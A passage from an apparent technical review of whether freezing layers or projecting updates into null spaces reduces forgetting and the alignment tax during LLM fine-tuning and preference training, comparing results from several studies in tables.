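|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary LoRA) | 44.58 | 59.46 | 5.78 | 3.98 |
| Random, first draw | 44.23 | 59.71 | 5.72 | 3.96 |
| Random, second draw | 43.98 | 59.11 | 5.62 | 3.89 |
| First in the network | 44.02 | 59.32 | 5.58 | 3.71 |
| Last in the network | 44.61 | 59.21 | 5.65 | 3.99 |
| Least important | 45.78 | 59.65 | 5.90 | 4.15 |

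Random freezing did no better than ordinary LoRA on most measures, and neither did freezing the first or last matrices. The gain on MMLU therefore didn't come simply from training fewer matrices, although two random draws are a small control group. The MT-Bench scores look noisy, because the same two setups scored 4.02 and 4.33 in the main results but 3.98 and 4.15 here, which cuts the gain from 0.31 to 0.17.

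The gain in knowledge was usually smaller too. Shi and colleagues report 20 comparisons between training with and without freezing, using four models and three datasets. Freezing raised MMLU scores in 19 of them, by about 0.6 points on average, and the 1.2-point gain on Llama 2-7B was the largest. The average change on HellaSwag was almost zero, and Llama 2-13B had losses of 1.0 and 0.6 points.

These comparisons are with ordinary SFT, not with the model before SFT, so they measure forgetting only indirectly. Shi and colleagues don't expect SFT to improve MMLU or HellaSwag, because models acquire that knowledge in pretraining. On that assumption, a higher score means better retention. But freezing more matrices didn't preserve more knowledge. Mistral-7B scored 62.09 on MMLU with only the top 10% of its matrices trained, 62.14 with the top 75% and 61.95 with all of them. Its MT-Bench score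 was lower with the top 10% trained (4.39) than with all of them (4.68). Freezing probably didn't help retention because ordinary LoRA had done little damage to Mistral's knowledge.

### Training only the middle layers

In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues studied whole blocks by comparing base and SFT versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In OLMo2-32B, the similarity between the two versions' internal activity stayed above 0.98 for the first 56 layers, on a scale where 1 means the same structure, and fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. When they fine-tuned OLMo2-13B themselves, the attention weights changed about twice as much in the last layer as in the early ones.

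They then divided each model's layers into five equal groups and put adapters in only some of the groups, keeping the number of trainable parameters nearly constant. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Group 1 is nearest the input.

| Model | Adapters in all groups | Best placement | Groups trained in best placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 28% | 37.5% | 2 |
| OLMo2-13B | 27% | 30% | 2, 3 and 4 |
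| OLMo2-32B | 29% | 32% | 2 and 3 |

Training only the first group gave 22% on the 13-billion-parameter model and 25% on the 32-billion-parameter model. Training only the last group of the smallest model gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for training all groups.

The large gain appeared in only one model, and the best placement differed from model to model. Picking the highest of several scores also makes any advantage look bigger than it is. Surprisingly, the 7-billion-parameter model beat the 32-billion one, which suggests that something besides placement was limiting the scores.

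*DiaBlo* (2025) trained only square blocks along the diagonal of each weight matrix, in one quarter of Llama3-8B's layers at a time. Accuracy on GSM8K was 60.7% for the earliest quarter, 58.9% for the next, 40.5% for the third and 31.6% for the last. In both studies, training the last layers worked poorly for mathematics, but the results for the first layers differed.

### Are the late layers where forgetting happens?

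A higher GSM8K score after training means that a model learned more mathematics or lost less of it, but the score doesn't measure other abilities. Zhao and colleagues still conclude that catastrophic forgetting happens mainly in the late layers, because these layers change most and so new information overwrites old information there. A large change in a weight doesn't necessarily damage an old ability, so the claim needs evidence from tests of old abilities.

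In one experiment, they exchanged groups of layers between the base and SFT versions. Replacing the first fifth of OLMo2-13B's layers lowered its MMLU score by 0.001, replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. These differences, equivalent to one to three answers per 1,000 questions, are too small to show where forgetting occurs.

Zhao and colleagues ran the only direct test of retention. They trained different parts of OLMo2-13B and then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better, on two test sets. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

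| Groups trained | Perplexity on IFEval | Perplexity on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.53 | 13.58 |
| All | 14.70 | 13.76 |
| 1 | 14.61 | 13.63 |
| 5 | 14.65 | 13.72 |
| 3 and 4 | 14.54 | 13.60 |

Training only the last group raised perplexity about three quarters as much as training every group. Training two middle groups barely raised it. This fits the claim about late layers, but the largest rise is only 1.3%, and it comes from one model. IFEval and MT-Bench also cover instructions and conversation, so small changes in perplexity there are weak evidence about facts, coding or reasoning. The middle version tested here also differs from the one that did best on GSM8K, which trained group 2 as well.

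Zhao and colleagues excluded models trained with RLHF or DPO, so their results don't show whether preference training affects the late layers the same way.

### Direct tests of old abilities

Zheng and colleagues used SFT to train three instruction-tuned models on mathematics, with and without freezing the bottom layer. In their method, freezing the bottom layers also freezes the input embeddings, the table that turns tokens into vectors. To measure old abilities before and after training, they averaged scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, reading and common sense.

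Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Adapt Matters*, also trained models on mathematics but used three commonsense tests to measure retention. They put adapters only in layers whose output vectors pointed in a noticeably different direction from their input vectors. Layers like these tended to have high Fisher values on the new task, so the method trains the layers to which that task is most sensitive. (EWC uses Fisher values from the old task to decide what to protect.)

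| Study and model | Old abilities before | After ordinary training | With some layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng, Llama-3-8B | 68.89 | 64.15 | 66.11 |
| Zheng, Mistral-8B | 71.97 | 57.42 | 63.96 |
| Zheng, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.15 | 72.55 | 73.18 |
| Pang, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 25.8 | 31.8 |
| Pang, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.1 | 43.8 | 58.1 |

Freezing the bottom layer prevented a little over 40% of the loss of general ability in Llama and Mistral, and scores on two mathematics tests stayed within a point of those from ordinary training. Qwen forgot nothing under ordinary training. When Zheng and colleagues trained all three models on code at the same learning rate, general ability rose slightly even without freezing, and freezing added only about 0.3 points.

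The learning rate mattered far more than freezing. At a rate four times higher, Llama's average fell to 22.66, and its math scores were also lower. Lowering the rate prevented about 90% of that loss, or 41 points, and freezing then recovered another two points. The experiment froze only the bottom layer, so it doesn't show that freezing a different layer would have worked less well.

On the larger model, Pang and colleagues' method reduced the drop in commonsense score from 15.3 points to 1.0, while the average mathematics score rose from 65.8 to 66.9. Ordinary LoRA with an added EWC penalty still lost 8.2 points on commonsense. But their method also uses fewer adapters than ordinary LoRA, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the placement of the adapters or their number made the difference.

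Some of the lost points probably reflect the format of the answers. Social IQa, one of the commonsense tests, offers three choices, so a model that had only lost knowledge should still score about 33% by guessing. Llama-3-8B scored 18.5% after ordinary LoRA, so it had probably stopped giving answers in the expected format. Selective training may have preserved the answer format more than the knowledge.

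Pang and colleagues mostly trained layers near the two ends of the network, where Fisher values were highest. This is nearly the opposite of training the middle layers, and it conflicts with freezing the bottom layer, yet all three approaches reduced measured forgetting. Training fewer layers may explain part of the reduction, but it can't easily explain Zheng and colleagues' result, since they trained every layer except one.

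Two further studies give reasons to doubt that the choice of layers matters much. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, models with 86.5% or 93% of their parameters frozen forgot about as much as fully trained ones, and forgetting fell markedly only when more than 95% were frozen. *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough* (2026) penalised changes to parts of a model instead of freezing them. The model scored 0.371 on MMLU before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it scored 0.367 when attention patterns in the middle layers were held close to their original values, and 0.358 when those in the last four layers were. The difference between these two scores is within the noise between runs. Penalising changes to the output matrix alone gave 0.375.

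### Freezing parts of every layer

Freezing one type of component in every layer can also reduce forgetting, sometimes only because the model learns less. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer questions about 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't. They then tested it on other facts it had known before training.

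| What trains | New facts learned | Old facts retained |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward parts only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Everything, without new facts in the data | not applicable | 95.8% |

Training only attention preserved old facts but kept the model from learning nearly all the new ones. Removing the new facts from the data worked slightly better, without freezing. When Kaplan and colleagues trained the same model on ordinary instructions, attention-only training again retained more facts than full training (86.0% compared with 79.5%) but won fewer AlpacaEval comparisons (47.2% compared with 50.5%). Self-distillation, which penalises the model for moving away from its earlier output probabilities, retained 85.2% of facts and won 52.3% of comparisons, so it largely avoided this trade-off without freezing anything.

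Attention-only training doesn't always protect knowledge. In a small experiment by Shi and colleagues, Llama 2-7B scored 42.03 on MMLU after attention-only training, compared with 43.18 after training all the matrices.

The reverse approach, freezing attention and training the rest, has done well in two studies. In Aguilar's experiment with invented facts, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on its worst old task fell from 58% to 36% when attention was frozen, and to 26% when the whole model was trained. The model recalled about 99% of the new facts either way, so the benefit can't have come from learning less.

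Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, froze one type of component at a time in three models with 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters. They measured forgetting as the rise in prediction loss on English text, code and mathematics. After training on English instructions, freezing attention reduced forgetting by 7% to 17% and learning by at most 1.5%. Freezing the feed-forward parts reduced forgetting by 28% to 45%, but it also reduced learning by 4% to 15%.

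When models were trained on Korean text, much of the forgetting came from changes to the output matrix, which is outside the layers. Each token has its own row in this matrix, and training lowers the scores of tokens that never appear in the new data. Adam, the optimizer, enlarges these small but persistent updates. In five models, freezing the output weights with the smallest typical gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting without reducing learning. The effect depends on the vocabulary of the new data. After training on English instructions, freezing the output matrix removed less than 3% of the forgetting in the two models whose input and output matrices were separate. Preference data in a language the model already uses are probably closer to the English case, but a study that freezes layers should still report whether it trained the output matrix.

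## Does preference training work when only some layers are trained?

Preference training can achieve much of its effect while most of a model's layers stay frozen, and in one experiment training a single layer worked nearly as well as training all of them. Whether freezing layers protects the model's abilities is much less certain, because few of the studies tested abilities and the best test found a large loss in one of two models.

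### An equal budget at different depths

The most carefully controlled experiment is in the current version of *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026). Chen and colleagues used DPO on 10,000 pairs from Anthropic's preference data to train Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, and Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32. They trained only low-rank adapters on the attention matrices, in a window of nine neighbouring layers in Qwen and eleven in Llama. They tried eight positions for the window and repeated each run with three random seeds.

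The matched-capacity control had thinner adapters in all the layers, giving it as many trainable parameters as the version with adapters in the middle third (4.686 million in Llama).

The table shows the average DPO loss on held-out pairs. Layers are counted from 1, and a model with no preference training has a loss of 0.6931.

| Adapters | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest window | 0.6919 | 0.6699 |
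| Best window | 0.6753 (layers 14–22) | 0.6559 (layers 7–17) |
| Middle third | 0.6769 (layers 11–19) | 0.6627 (layers 12–22) |
| Highest window | 0.6854 | 0.6817 |
| All layers, matched capacity | 0.6856 | 0.6684 |
| All layers, rank 16 | 0.6742 | 0.6546 |

With the same number of trainable parameters, adapters on the middle third of the layers lowered the loss by 0.0086 more than the all-layer control did on Qwen, and by 0.0057 more on Llama. These differences are small in absolute terms, but so were the total reductions in loss. The middle adapters lowered the loss about twice as much as the control did on Qwen, and about a quarter more on Llama.

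All runs used the same learning rate, but on preferred answers the middle version of Qwen diverged from the starting model two and a half times as much as the control. A higher learning rate for the control might have closed some of the gap. The Llama result is harder to explain this way, because the two versions diverged equally and the middle one still had the lower loss.

Full-rank adapters in every layer had the lowest loss, with about three times as many parameters. For comparison, Chen and colleagues chose the most central window with nearly the lowest loss in each model, which was the middle third in Qwen and layers 10 to 20 in Llama. In both models, the difference between training this window and training all layers was too small to distinguish from variation between seeds. In the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, training all layers was clearly better than training the middle third (a loss of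 0.6674 against 0.6746), but the 14-billion-parameter version showed no clear difference.

Training only a window of layers could still be worthwhile if it taught the same preferences while disturbing the model less. In Llama, the best window's KL divergence from the starting model was 66% of that from all-layer training, but its average margin between preferred and rejected answers was also smaller, at 82%. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, and 0.82² is 0.67, so a smaller update to all layers would have had about the same result. In Qwen, the best window's margin was 84% of that from all-layer training, which implies a divergence of 71%, but the actual figure was 44%. This hints that the choice of layers matters, though the comparison covers only the model's outputs on preference data and not its other abilities.

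### What the judges preferred

Lower loss did not reliably produce better answers. Two language models, DeepSeek-v4-pro and GPT-5.5, judged pairs of the trained models' answers to 1,000 prompts. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, and the pair counted as a tie if the judge's verdict changed. The table shows wins minus losses for the restricted version, in percentage points. An asterisk marks results whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

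| Comparison | DeepSeek-v4-pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, middle third against all layers | −4.3 | −2.9 |
| Qwen, middle third against matched control | +8.1* | +4.9 |
| Llama, chosen window against all layers | −6.1* | −7.7* |
| Llama, middle third against matched control | −7.6* | −8.3* |

On Llama, both judges preferred all-layer training, even when it used no more parameters than the middle adapters. On Qwen, they were undecided between the middle third and all layers, and one clearly preferred the middle third to the control.

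Three people also compared answers from the chosen-window and all-layer models on 120 prompts per model. They favoured all-layer training by 8.9 points on Qwen and 6.9 on Llama, but both intervals include zero. They read the English answers in Chinese translation, which may have hidden or added differences in style.

AlpacaEval 2 ranked the Llama models differently. The model with only its middle third trained won 7.6% of comparisons with the benchmark's baseline answers, and the matched control won 6.0%, each with a standard error of nearly one percentage point. All these comparisons used answers from one of the three training seeds, so they don't show how much the judges' verdicts would vary between training runs.

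### Removing adapters after training

Chen and colleagues also switched off some of the adapters in the models that had them in every layer. The table shows how much of the improvement in loss remained when only one third of the network kept its adapters. It also shows how the overall rating from a third judge, Qwen3-Max, changed on a scale from 1 to 5 when they switched off the adapters in only that part of the network.

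| Third of the network | Qwen, gain kept | Llama, gain kept | Qwen, change in rating | Llama, change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15.7% | 49.7% | −0.10 | −0.45 |
| Middle | 76.5% | 64.5% | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Last | 29.1% | 12.7% | +0.07 | +0.02 |

The middle adapters alone kept most of the improvement in loss. The shares kept by each third add up to more than 100% in both models, so the effects of the thirds partly overlap.

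In the ratings, however, removing the middle adapters had no detectable effect on either model's answers, while removing those in the first third of the layers made Llama's answers clearly worse. This may help explain the judges' preferences on Llama, because the matched control has adapters in the early layers and the middle version doesn't. The middle version may have fitted the preference pairs well but missed changes that matter when the model writes its own answers.

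However, the later adapters were trained alongside the early ones and may simply work badly without them. Removing adapters after training, like restoring old weights, is a different test from leaving a layer untrained from the start. Chen and colleagues therefore do not assign an exclusive function to any part of the network.

### The claim about the alignment tax

The first version of the paper, from 2025, claimed much more. It described experiments that trained adapters in one third of the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, and concluded that every such strategy avoided the alignment tax, which here meant a fall in coherence. DeepSeek-R1 judged answers from all-layer DPO more coherent than the untrained model's in 38% of comparisons and less coherent in 50%, a net result of −12 points.

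The first version's results don't support the conclusion. It compared the restricted models only with all-layer DPO, not with the untrained model. Training only the last third of the layers scored 10 points higher on coherence than all-layer DPO, training the first third scored 3 points higher, and training the middle third scored 3 points lower. Since all-layer DPO had already reduced coherence, training the middle third probably reduced it too. The first version also had no matched-capacity control.

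The current version reverses the ranking of the layers. The last third, which performed best in 2025, was among the worst places to train in both models when measured by loss. An audit had found an error in how the software tokenized the boundary between prompt and answer for older adapters, so Chen and colleagues excluded those adapters from their main results. The corrected experiments support the narrower claim that the middle layers are a good place to train a small number of parameters when the goal is a low DPO loss.

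Neither version reports a test of knowledge or mathematics such as MMLU or GSM8K. The first relies on the judge's ratings. The second adds IFEval, a test of instruction following, where 27 of 28 differences between ways of placing the adapters were too small to distinguish from zero. Those comparisons leave out the untrained model, so they can't show whether preference training made the model less capable. In an exploratory test on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, the untrained Qwen chose the right answer 31.0% of the time and the trained versions 31.3% to 31.6%.

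Another exploratory experiment shows that weak training can easily be mistaken for protection. On HelpSteer2, a different set of preferences, the untrained Qwen had an average rating of 3.07. The rating fell to 2.90 after all-layer training, 2.88 after training the middle third, and 3.05 after training the last third. The last-third adapters caused the smallest drop, but their training loss was still 0.6929, so they had learned almost nothing.

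### Training one layer

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, trained as little as one layer. They first gave Llama-3.1-8B ordinary SFT on conversations, then used DPO on preferences about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The table shows win rates on two sets of user prompts, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, with another language model as judge. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for answer length.

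| Layers trained with DPO | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| Top layer | 8.2% | 4.0% |
| Top three | 10.4% | 4.1% |
| Bottom layer | 24.8% | 14.9% |
| Bottom three | 25.3% | 16.4% |
| All | 26.2% | 20.2% |

Training only the bottom layer gave over 90% of the gain on Arena-Hard and about 70% of the gain on AlpacaEval. A change in the bottom layer passes through 31 frozen layers, which can turn it into many different changes in the answer, whereas a change in the top layer goes almost straight to the output. Passing through so many layers also gives a bottom-layer change more ways to disturb old abilities, as with the shared weight in the toy network.

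Zhu and colleagues tested no middle layers, and they used one learning rate for all four restricted versions, while the all-layer result came from the best of several settings. Their other experiments show that the learning rate matters a great deal. When they cut it to a tenth on Qwen2.5-7B, full DPO rose from 31.0% to 45.5% on Arena-Hard, while a rank-8 LoRA fell from 41.5% to 11.3%. The top layer might therefore have done much better at another rate. The version that trained only this layer scored 5.67 on MT-Bench, below the SFT model's scores on both the first turn (6.99) and the second (6.43), so training had damaged the model as well as teaching it little.

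The two Llama experiments agree in part, since both found that the lowest layers learned more than the highest ones. On Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues' lowest window learned almost nothing, yet Zhu and colleagues got strong results from training at the bottom of the same network. Zhu and colleagues trained a whole layer, including its feed-forward part. That layer has 222 million parameters, nearly 70 times as many as Chen and colleagues' attention adapters. They also used a different dataset and a much smaller β, which lets the model change more. A layer that seems unable to learn preferences with one method may therefore learn them well with another.

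### A new bottom layer

For that Qwen experiment, Zhu and colleagues added a new layer and trained only that layer. They copied the bottom layer, set the final weights of the copy's attention and feed-forward parts to zero, and placed the copy before the original layers. A layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a copy that outputs zero leaves the stream unchanged. At the start of training, the model therefore behaves exactly like the original.

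The design also keeps the old model available. During use, the software runs the prompt both with and without the new layer and combines the two sets of scores for the next token:

combined scores = λ · (scores with the new layer) + (1 − λ) · (scores without it)

Setting λ to 0 gives the SFT model, 1 gives the trained model, and values above 1 exaggerate the effect of training. Running both paths doubles the memory needed to store the model's running context.

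The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The second turn of MT-Bench asks a follow-up question.

| Model | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench, first turn | MT-Bench, second turn | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only (λ = 0) | 8.3% | 7.43 | 7.01 | 82.2% | 71.4% |
| New layer, λ = 0.5 | 30.5% | 8.17 | 7.53 | 77.8% | 70.8% |
| New layer, λ = 1 | 45.1% | 8.21 | 6.70 | 72.7% | 70.4% |
| New layer, λ = 2 | 50.3% | 8.51 | 5.58 | 65.5% | 69.3% |
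| Full DPO | 45.5% | 8.21 | 7.80 | not reported | not reported |

At λ = 1, the new layer matched full DPO on Arena-Hard and on the first turn of MT-Bench. On the second turn, the new layer scored below the SFT model, while full DPO scored above it. In one example, the model solved a puzzle about parked cars and then, when asked to list the cars' colours in order, ignored the puzzle and ranked car colours by popularity. A separate comparison with LoRA lists an MT-Bench score of 8.21 for both the new layer and full DPO, but these are first-turn scores, so they don't show the second-turn drop.

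Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to preference data that contain only single-turn conversations. When they first trained a Qwen model on the multi-turn SFT data a second time, its second-turn score rose slightly with the new layer, from 7.20 to 7.39. But the data can't be the whole cause, since full DPO improved with the same preference pairs. Perhaps training all the layers let the model learn the preferences with less interference in how it used earlier turns.

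The 9.5-point loss on GSM8K is larger than the second-turn result suggests, though Zhu and colleagues call it a slight decrease. Part of the loss may come from a change in how the model formats its answers, which they didn't check. The loss grew steadily with λ. At half strength, the model kept about 60% of the gain on Arena-Hard and lost about half as much on GSM8K, so weakening the change improved the trade-off only a little.

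The same method caused no such loss in Llama-3.1-8B. GSM8K rose from 57.0% to 60.7%, MMLU stayed within 0.2 points, and the second-turn score rose from 6.43 to 7.13. TruthfulQA scores rose in both models. Confining training to one layer did not prevent a loss in Qwen, even though every original weight stayed frozen. We can't tell whether it made the loss smaller or larger, because Zhu and colleagues did not run any of these ability tests on the models trained with full DPO.

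### Freezing layers to save memory

Developers froze most of a model during RLHF to save memory before anyone proposed doing so to protect abilities. Reinforcement learning needs several models in memory at once, including the model in training, a fixed copy for the KL penalty, and one or more reward models. If their lower layers are identical and frozen, one copy of those layers is enough.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters that answers questions with quotations from web pages. During reinforcement learning, the first 48 of its 80 layers stayed frozen to reduce memory use. According to the paper, Perez and colleagues had frozen 80% of the layers in an earlier project. Training the other 32 layers raised the share of answers that people rated both plausible and supported by the quotation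 from 50.4% after supervised fine-tuning to 60.9% on short factual questions, and from 36.4% to 46.3% on questions needing an explanation. There was no run with all layers trained, and the models did not improve on TruthfulQA.

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes Sparrow, a dialogue model from DeepMind. DeepMind froze the bottom 64 of its 80 layers and trained only the top 16, both in the reward models and during reinforcement learning. Five models could then share the frozen layers, which reduced their combined total from 400 layers to 144 (64 + 5 × 16). Training on both preferences and rules made Sparrow break fewer rules when people tried to provoke it, and people still preferred its answers to those of the original model with a prompt. So the top fifth of a 70-billion-parameter model can learn a good deal from preferences, which makes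 Zhu and colleagues' poor results with one to three top layers seem less likely to hold in general.

Open software adopted the same option. *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (2023) trained a comparison model with PPO using trlx, a library from the research group CarperAI. The settings for that model list two unfrozen layers. The search for good settings varied the learning rate and the KL penalty but not the number of unfrozen layers.

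Adapters later made it possible to share memory without choosing layers. In *Efficient RLHF* (2023), the model in training and the critic, which predicts its reward, have separate LoRA weights on one shared base. Switching those weights off recovers the reference model and the reward model. Choosing layers can still save some memory. Chen and colleagues' middle adapters used about 23% less peak memory and took about 17% less time per step than adapters in all layers. The matched control saved almost nothing, so the savings came from the adapters' position, probably because gradients need to travel back only as far as the lowest adapter.

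This early work shows that partly frozen models can learn from human preferences at a large scale, but none of it tested whether freezing preserved the models' abilities.

### Related tests from 2026

No one seems to have directly replicated either layer comparison. The closest recent experiment is in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* by Li, Li and Zhou (2026). They used reinforcement learning to improve a model that reasons about images, rewarding correct answers instead of preferred ones. In each run, they froze one third of the layers and trained the rest. The table shows percentage scores on text-only mathematics and on a test of whether the model reasons equally well from an image and a description of it, as well as the average score on three visual mathematics benchmarks.

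| Training | Text mathematics | Image and description | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26 | 21 | 34.0 |
| All layers | 34 | 29 | 33.3 |
| First third frozen | 36 | 31 | 34.6 |
| Middle third frozen | 38 | 29 | 32.6 |
| Last third frozen | 34 | 27 | 33.2 |

Li, Li and Zhou's figures don't support their conclusion that freezing the last third of the layers eliminates the gains from reinforcement learning. With the last third frozen, the model improved on text mathematics exactly as much as with all layers trained, and it kept three quarters of the gain on the image test. Freezing the middle third gave the highest score on text mathematics, although a separate measure of vision fell from 34 to 25. Averaged over the three benchmarks, reinforcement learning with all layers trained produced no gain for freezing to remove. Freezing the first third did best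 overall, but by only a point or two.

Sometimes it's worth keeping a model's routing stable rather than freezing a layer. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward units called experts. DPO made this model less accurate than it was after SFT, but the same recipe didn't cause this problem in an ordinary model. The developers suspected the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across the experts, which they had tuned for the higher learning rates of earlier stages. After DPO with these mechanisms on, 54% of tokens went to a different top expert than before, compared with 5% when they were off. Researchers who froze whole layers could have missed this cause, or credited the frozen layers with a benefit that came from keeping the routing stable.

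### The experiments side by side

The table collects the experiments that trained chosen layers on preferences. Figures in brackets are for training all layers, where a study reported them.

| Study and model | Layers trained | Preference result | Abilities measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Adapters in 11–19 of 28 | Held-out loss 0.693 to 0.677 (0.674); judges undecided against all layers | IFEval, no clear difference from all layers; TruthfulQA, no clear change |
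| Chen and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Adapters in 10–20 of 32 | Held-out loss 0.693 to 0.658 (0.655); judges preferred all layers | IFEval, no clear difference from all layers |
| Zhu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Bottom layer | Arena-Hard 3.6% to 24.8% (26.2%) | Conversation only (MT-Bench) |
| Zhu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Top layer | Arena-Hard 3.6% to 8.2% (26.2%) | Conversation only (MT-Bench) |
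| Zhu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | New bottom layer | Arena-Hard 3.6% to 24.4% (26.2%) | GSM8K up 3.6 points; MMLU up 0.1 |
| Zhu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | New bottom layer | Arena-Hard 8.3% to 45.1% (45.5%) | GSM8K down 9.5 points; MMLU down 1.0 |
| GopherCite, 280 billion parameters | Last 32 of 80 | Well-supported short answers 50.4% to 60.9% | TruthfulQA, no improvement |
| Sparrow, 70 billion parameters | Last 16 of 80 | Fewer broken rules; answers preferred to the prompted original's | Quality of supporting evidence |

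## Is it better to protect directions in the weights than whole layers?

Training only some layers makes sense if values and abilities sit at different depths, but there is little evidence that they do. Mukherjee and colleagues found that in models trained with every layer free to change, nearly all the layers had a similar share of changed weights. Alternatively, every layer might serve both abilities and values but use different directions for them. A direction is a fixed mixture of the numbers in a vector. A layer whose input vectors have 4,096 numbers has 4,096 independent directions, and ordinary tasks may use some of them heavily and others hardly at all. Training could then change every layer without damaging abilities, as long as the changes respond only to directions that ordinary tasks hardly use.

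### The null-space condition

Let W be a weight matrix, and let the columns of K be the input vectors it receives while the model works on general tasks. Its outputs are WK. If training adds a change D, the outputs become

(W + D)K = WK + DK

so they stay the same exactly when DK = 0. A change with this property lies in the null space of K.

Suppose K contains a single input, (1, 0), and the layer has one output. For any input (x₁, x₂), the change D = (d₁, d₂) adds d₁x₁ + d₂x₂ to that output. If DK = 0, d₁ must be zero, but d₂ can take any value.

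| Input | Change in output |
|---|---|
| (1, 0), protected | 0 |
| (1, 1) | d₂ |
| (2, 0) | 0 |

The input (1, 1) might come from a harmful request, with the same first number as an ordinary request and a second number that marks the harm. Training can change its output by any amount. The input (2, 0) was never in K, but it is a multiple of one that was, so its output can't change either. If an unwanted habit such as flattery depends only on the first number, no change in the null space can remove it.

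This is a serious limit when the goal is to change values. Requests for help with a weapon differ from ordinary prompts, but flattery and dishonesty appear in answers to ordinary questions, and K is meant to contain those questions. Freezing layers doesn't have this problem, because the trained layers can still change the answer to any prompt.

A frozen layer can still receive new inputs if a layer below it is trained. The null-space condition prevents this on the protected texts, provided that training obeys it in every matrix it changes. The first layer's outputs on those texts then stay the same, so the second layer receives the same inputs as before, and so on up the network.

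In practice, the condition can hold only approximately, because a model processes far more tokens than a layer has directions, and together those tokens use nearly all the directions. In the example, adding the input (1, 0.01) to K would force d₂ to zero as well and rule out any change. Algorithms therefore treat rarely used directions as unused.

### Null-space constrained policy optimization

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, turned the condition into a training method, NSPO:

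1. Run the starting model on 1,000 examples of common sense, mathematics and code, and collect the inputs K to each weight matrix.
2. Compute KKᵀ, whose eigenvalues show how strongly those inputs use each direction. Keep only the directions with eigenvalues below 0.0005, as the columns of a matrix Û.
3. During reinforcement learning, multiply each gradient by ÛÛᵀ, which removes the part that would respond to heavily used directions.

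The underlying algorithm samples several answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. A safety classifier scored the answers to about 11,000 training prompts. Niu and colleagues dropped the usual KL penalty because it pulls the model back toward its less safe starting point.

A small enough projected step provably doesn't work against the safety objective. The proof that the model keeps its capabilities assumes plain gradient descent. Adam scales each weight's step separately, which can turn a projected step back toward protected directions.

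The table compares NSPO with two other methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. BFPO is a preference method that also trains on general data. Harmful answers are measured as the share of unsafe SORRY-Bench requests that the model complied with.

| Safety training | Llama, harmful answers | Llama, GSM8K | Qwen, harmful answers | Qwen, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 75.4% | 41.9% | 81.7% |
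| DPO on safety labels | 14.8% | 62.6% | 40.9% | 80.7% |
| BFPO | 29.7% | 78.3% | 34.3% | 83.9% |
| NSPO | 16.8% | 76.4% | 19.5% | 82.0% |

NSPO made Llama about as safe as DPO did on this test, without DPO's 13-point loss in mathematics. Across seven ability tests and both models, NSPO's largest loss was 2.9 points, on AlpacaEval.

The methods in the table differ in algorithm and data as well as in projection, so a second experiment, which used the same reinforcement learning throughout, is more informative. Training without any constraint made the models safe but damaged their abilities. Adding the KL penalty preserved their abilities but lost much of the safety gain, while projection preserved most of both. However, the experiment tested the KL penalty only at its default strength, and a weaker penalty might have come closer to projection's results.

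Projection still involves a trade-off between safety and general abilities. When Niu and colleagues raised the number of general examples from 500 to 2,000, abilities improved and safety declined. We would expect this from the two-number example, because each protected input leaves fewer directions free to change.

### Protecting losses instead of inputs

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, treat safety training as a new task that can overwrite earlier ones, which they protect with a much looser constraint. Let g be the gradient of the model's loss on some general examples. A small change Δ to the weights changes that loss by about g · Δ, so a change at right angles to g leaves the loss almost unchanged. Before each safety update, their method, OGPSA, subtracts the part of the update that lies along g. If g is (1, 0) and the safety gradient is (3,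 4), the model is updated using (0, 4).

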